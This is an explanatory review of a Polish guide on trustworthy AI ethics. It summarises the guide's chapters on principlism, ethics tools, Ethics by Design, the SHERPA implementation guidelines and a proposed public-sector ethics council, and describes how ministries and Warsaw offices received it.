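Chojnowski wrote the foreword and two chapters, one on what trustworthy AI means and one on how organisations that use AI can meet its requirements. Sroka wrote two, on fundamental rights and on what the government should do. Three lawyers, Alicja Kaszuba, Ewelina Bogiel and Marzena Tyl, wrote about the relation between ethics and law, the weaknesses of principlism, and the available ethics tools. Iwona Karkliniewska, an innovation specialist, covered the problems organisations face, and Anna Kowalska covered Ethics by Design.

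The guide is mainly for organisations that use AI, though Kowalska addresses those that build it and Sroka's last chapter addresses central government. In the foreword, Chojnowski advises readers to keep the original EU documents at hand, because he and his colleagues intended the guide as an aid to using them, not a replacement.

He deliberately left out the text of the AI Act because the group wanted to concentrate on ethics. He also left out technical standards, because copyright protects their wording and he thought any discussion of them would have been superficial. These are sensible reasons, but an office that relies on the guide alone won't find out whether the law treats its system as high-risk. It also won't learn the government's view, although ministry staff helped to organise the work and a state IT centre proofread and designed the document.

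### From principles to tools

Chojnowski's chapter on trustworthy AI starts with a doubt about the term. At the Center's June 2022 conference, "Co poza zbiorem zasad?" ("What lies beyond a set of principles?"), Paul Nemitz of the European Commission argued that people should stay critical of every form of power, including power exercised through technology, and be particularly cautious about trusting AI. Chojnowski answers that readers should look past the word "trustworthy" to the principles and requirements behind it.

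He also finds the guidelines partly muddled. For example, they treat robustness as a component of trustworthy AI separate from ethics, but then discuss it as one of the requirements derived from ethical principles. He also asks whether the principles only forbid abuses or also give people a reason to build beneficial systems. In the guidelines' example of software that predicts crime, preventing harm conflicts with respect for autonomy and privacy. This conflict arises only if preventing harm is a reason to build the software, and Chojnowski thinks the guidelines don't settle whether it is. When requirements conflict, he wants organisations to reason through the conflict and, if they find no ethically acceptable compromise, to stop developing or using the system in that form.

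Bogiel takes up a more general objection. In "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI" (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI ethics with medical ethics, which works from a similar short list of principles. As Bogiel summarises him, medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

- **A common aim.** Doctors must defend their patients' interests, even against the institution they work for. AI has no clear equivalent of the patient, and developers may want different things from users.
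- **A professional history.** Doctors have refined their norms over centuries, and nobody can practise without a licence. AI developers come from many disciplines with different cultures and incentives.
- **Proven methods.** Ethics committees and professional boards help doctors apply principles to hard cases. AI developers are still testing their methods, often behind closed doors, and bringing in ethicists or outside groups costs time and money.
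- **Accountability.** Doctors who break the rules face sanctions. Programmers face none that could end their careers.

Bogiel largely accepts this. She replies that principles are an important step but are of little use without ways to put them into practice, and that at worst companies may exploit them to improve their image. She refers readers to Ethics by Design for a method. This helps, but a design method can't give programmers a shared aim or a licence they could lose. The AI Act provides some accountability, though its fines fall mainly on organisations.

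Tyl's chapter is about whether good tools exist. She summarises a September 2021 paper by Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman, "Putting AI ethics to work: are the tools fit for purpose?". Ayling and Chapman identified 169 frameworks for AI ethics and analysed the 39 that remained after they applied exclusion criteria. They also distinguished nine existing approaches to assessing a technology's effects, for instance on the environment, human rights or privacy. They looked at the stages of an AI system's life, from defining the business problem to monitoring the finished product.

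The tools fell into three groups: impact assessments, audits, and technical tools for checking training data or models. An impact assessment before a purchase helps a buyer decide whether to go ahead. An audit takes place after deployment, follows a fixed procedure and needs a third party to verify it.

Tyl writes that Ayling and Chapman found that developers and buyers struggled to choose among so many different tools. None of the tools rested on specific legislation, so using them was a form of voluntary self-regulation, whereas audits in other fields follow national or international rules and get an outside check. The tools were also made for developers and senior decision-makers, and did little to involve the other people a system affects. Involving those people properly would mean giving them some power over priorities.

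Tyl concludes that the tools need to fit the law more closely and admits that the study is older than ChatGPT. She does not list the 39 tools or recommend any of them, so readers have to look for them in the original paper.

### Building a system: Ethics by Design

The guide's version of Ethics by Design comes from SIENNA, an EU research project on the ethics of human genomics, robotics and AI. Developers who use it treat ethical requirements like requirements for reliability or security. Kowalska argues for starting early because many ethical problems come from the data and the choice of modelling method, both of which a team settles near the beginning of a project.

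The method has five levels, which run from the abstract to the concrete:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The basic ethical aims | Fairness |
| Requisites | Conditions the system must meet to respect a value | The system shows no racial bias |
| Guidelines | Tasks for each phase of development | Test the data for bias while collecting it, and correct any bias before use |
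| Methodologies | The team's own way of organising its work, to which it fits these tasks | Repeat the test in every development cycle |
| Tools and methods | Specific techniques for doing each task | A program that compares error rates between groups |

The first three examples are Kowalska's, and the last two are added here to complete the chain. She lists six values: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, accountability and oversight, and transparency. They largely match the EU's seven requirements, except that she does not list technical robustness separately.

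Kowalska then assigns tasks to six stages of development, which a team can also repeat in cycles. The guide has no worked case, so the following one is an illustration. A city housing office wants a system that reads applications for emergency housing and puts the urgent ones at the top of the pile. The supplier would proceed roughly as follows:

1. **Objectives.** The team asks, ideally with a professional AI ethicist, whether the system's purpose could restrict people's rights, deceive them, discriminate against them or harm them. Sorting by urgency seems acceptable. Rejecting applications automatically probably wouldn't be.
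2. **Requirements.** The team checks its specification for ethical problems. Kowalska warns that deep learning may be the wrong choice for a system that has to be highly transparent. The office must be able to tell applicants why they are waiting, so a simpler model may be better.
3. **High-level design.** The team decides who will oversee the ethics of the project, and what happens if that person disagrees with the developers or the client. It plans a log of the system's decisions and a way for officials to change the order.
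4. **Data.** The team uses only the personal data it needs and checks that all groups are represented. If most past applications came through a website, it has to find more handwritten ones, which in this city come mainly from older people.
5. **Detailed design and construction.** Developers keep checking for bias, document the code and try out the interface with different kinds of users.
6. **Testing.** The team compares the results with the original aims, and finds out whether officials understand what the system can and can't do.

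Suppose the team tests the system on 200 old applications that officials had judged urgent, 150 typed and 50 handwritten. It flags 135 of the typed ones and 30 of the handwritten ones. That is 90% of the typed applications but only 60% of the handwritten ones, so older people in need would be more likely to wait. The team has to go back to its data, even though the system flagged 165 of the 200 applications overall.

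Kowalska admits that the method is still general. She would like someone to write separate instructions for systems that work with images, text and tables, with suggested tools for each. Until then, teams without an ethicist have to work out a lot themselves. The housing supplier would know from her chapter to look for bias, but not to compare typed with handwritten forms, or how large a gap it may tolerate.

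### Buying and using a system: the SHERPA guidelines

Chojnowski's second chapter is for the many organisations that buy AI systems but never build one. It explains guidelines from SHERPA, another EU project, which had the same leaders as SIENNA. His own label for the approach is "Ethically aligned Implementation".

The SHERPA researchers combined COBIT and ITIL, two well-known models of how organisations run their IT. In the combined model, the board sets the IT strategy and executives manage IT services in five stages, from planning to monitoring. The researchers then attached 72 detailed requirements to the model. Nine are general. The other 63 come under seven headings that nearly match the EU's requirements. (Chojnowski gives their number as 62, but he numbers them from 10 to 72.)

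Privacy and data governance has 17 of the 63 requirements, more than any other heading. Fairness has 12, accountability 10 and transparency 9. Robustness and well-being have six each, and human agency, freedom and dignity has only three. These numbers are a poor measure of importance, since some requirements are short and others are detailed. Still, only one of the 72 concerns the board, which is striking given Chojnowski's long-standing interest in senior leaders.

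Chojnowski explains how all these parts fit together but deliberately leaves out what the individual requirements contain, so readers need to look them up in the SHERPA document. Without it, the chapter gives only numbered items and the links between them, which makes it the hardest in the guide to use. He concedes that the scheme looks complicated and that the SHERPA document adds to the confusion by using the word "requirement" for three different things. He also thinks the scheme takes more work to apply than Ethics by Design, but that the extra work may make an organisation think harder about its own needs.

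The housing office could go through the five stages like this. The steps are again an illustration, based on Chojnowski's summary of the EU requirements:

| Stage | What the office might do |
|---|---|
| Operational strategy | Decide whether it needs the system at all, and name an official who answers for it |
| Procurement or design | Ask bidders for separate accuracy figures for typed and handwritten forms, and for access for auditors |
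| Implementation and deployment | Tell applicants that AI sorts their forms, train staff, set up a complaints procedure and prepare for breakdowns |
| Operation | Let officials change the order of applications and record their reasons |
| Monitoring, evaluation and improvement | Repeat the accuracy test regularly, and stop using the system if nobody can close the gap |

The office also has to decide how closely people should supervise the system. Chojnowski describes three arrangements from the EU guidelines. With a "human in the loop", an official can intervene in every decision, for example by checking each application's place in the queue. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor how it works. With a "human in command", someone oversees the system's general operation and decides whether and when to use it. Checking every application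 is the safest arrangement, but the system saves no time if the checks take as long as sorting the applications by hand.

### Recommendations to the government

In the final chapter Sroka proposes a Central AI Ethics Council for the whole public sector, an advisory body at a ministry or the Prime Minister's Chancellery. It would write common standards, consult on AI projects before and during their use, and track their effects on society. It would also list the institutions whose AI matters most to the public, such as the social insurance institution, the health fund, the police and the courts. An independent panel would review the ethics of their systems at the start and at regular intervals. Anyone could report abuses, and the government would publish regular reports.

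As part of this plan, Sroka wants AI ethics training for public employees at every level and certificates for AI specialists in the public sector. The certificates are the guide's closest equivalent to the professional licensing that Mittelstadt found missing, although Sroka doesn't mention a penalty for working without one. He also doesn't give a syllabus, number of hours, budget or timetable.

His opening chapter gives the philosophical reason for such training. General principles can't anticipate every case, and sometimes duties conflict. Drawing on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, Sroka argues that ethical education develops practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a general norm requires in a particular situation. An official who knows that AI must be fair still has to decide what to do about the handwritten forms. Karkliniewska recommends that companies and other organisations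 provide continuous training for users of AI systems as well as for programmers.

Sroka also proposes making ethics a condition of public grants for AI projects, both when officials assess an application and while the project is running. He asks for a public information campaign and for grants to research centres and think tanks that work on ethical AI. The Center, on whose council he sat, would be an obvious candidate for such a grant.

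It is not known whether the government had adopted any of these proposals by late 2026. In February of that year, the Ministry of Digital Affairs was still updating the national AI policy and preparing a Polish law on AI systems.

### Reception

The ministry announced the guide on 31 January 2025, two days before the AI Act's duty to ensure staff "AI literacy" took effect. In its notice on gov.pl, it presented the authors as experts who had tackled the ethical challenges facing organisations that use AI.

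A year later, the ministry (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) published its own guide for officials, *Przewodnik po sztucznej inteligencji dla administracji publicznej* ("A Guide to Artificial Intelligence for Public Administration"). Its bibliography omits the GRAI guide but includes a 2025 study of what training civil servants want. The ministry's guide is also more practical. It covers the AI Act and data protection law, gives sample prompts, and lists things to do and avoid. For instance, officials should not enter citizens' national identity numbers into AI tools or approve a system's proposed decision without reviewing it. A clerk could apply these rules the same day, which would be harder with the SHERPA chapter.

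The Center had more visible influence on Warsaw's city hall, which presented guidelines on generative AI four days before the ministry announced the GRAI guide. In an interview with Cupriak (2025), *Warszawa wyznacza kierunek*, project coordinator Michał Kuszewski said that staff from eight city offices worked with SWPS University, the consultancy EGO, and the Center. The city also held workshops where employees talked about their worries and expectations, and many asked whether AI would replace them. Kuszewski did not say who ran the workshops or what each partner contributed.

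The result was a detailed handbook for staff and a short code for residents, both based on seven rules, the first of which is that AI should support people and not replace them. The city planned to train its employees in the rules and was testing them on an assistant that helps staff find activities for older residents. Other local governments had asked about the documents, and Kuszewski had presented them in the town of Zduńska Wola. He did not mention the GRAI guide.

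Warsaw's road authority, Zarząd Dróg Miejskich, then issued its own rules, *Kierunki odpowiedzialnego wykorzystania generatywnej sztucznej inteligencji w Zarządzie Dróg Miejskich* (2025). Their list of the seven EU requirements matches Chojnowski's chapter almost word for word, including the remark that accountability complements all the others. The document cites the EU guidelines but not his chapter. The road authority may have copied from the guide, or both texts may draw on material that the Center had prepared earlier, perhaps for city hall.

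These rules give some idea of how the seven requirements apply in an office. A second person must check AI output before publication. When the authority orders a new AI tool, the specification includes ethical requirements and gives them the same weight as security. Employees log each decision that AI helped them make. Staff should also ask the tool how it arrived at its answer and what data it used. This instruction is weaker, because a chatbot can invent its sources as easily as its answer, so staff can't rely on the reply instead of checking.

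No published review or criticism of the GRAI guide is known.
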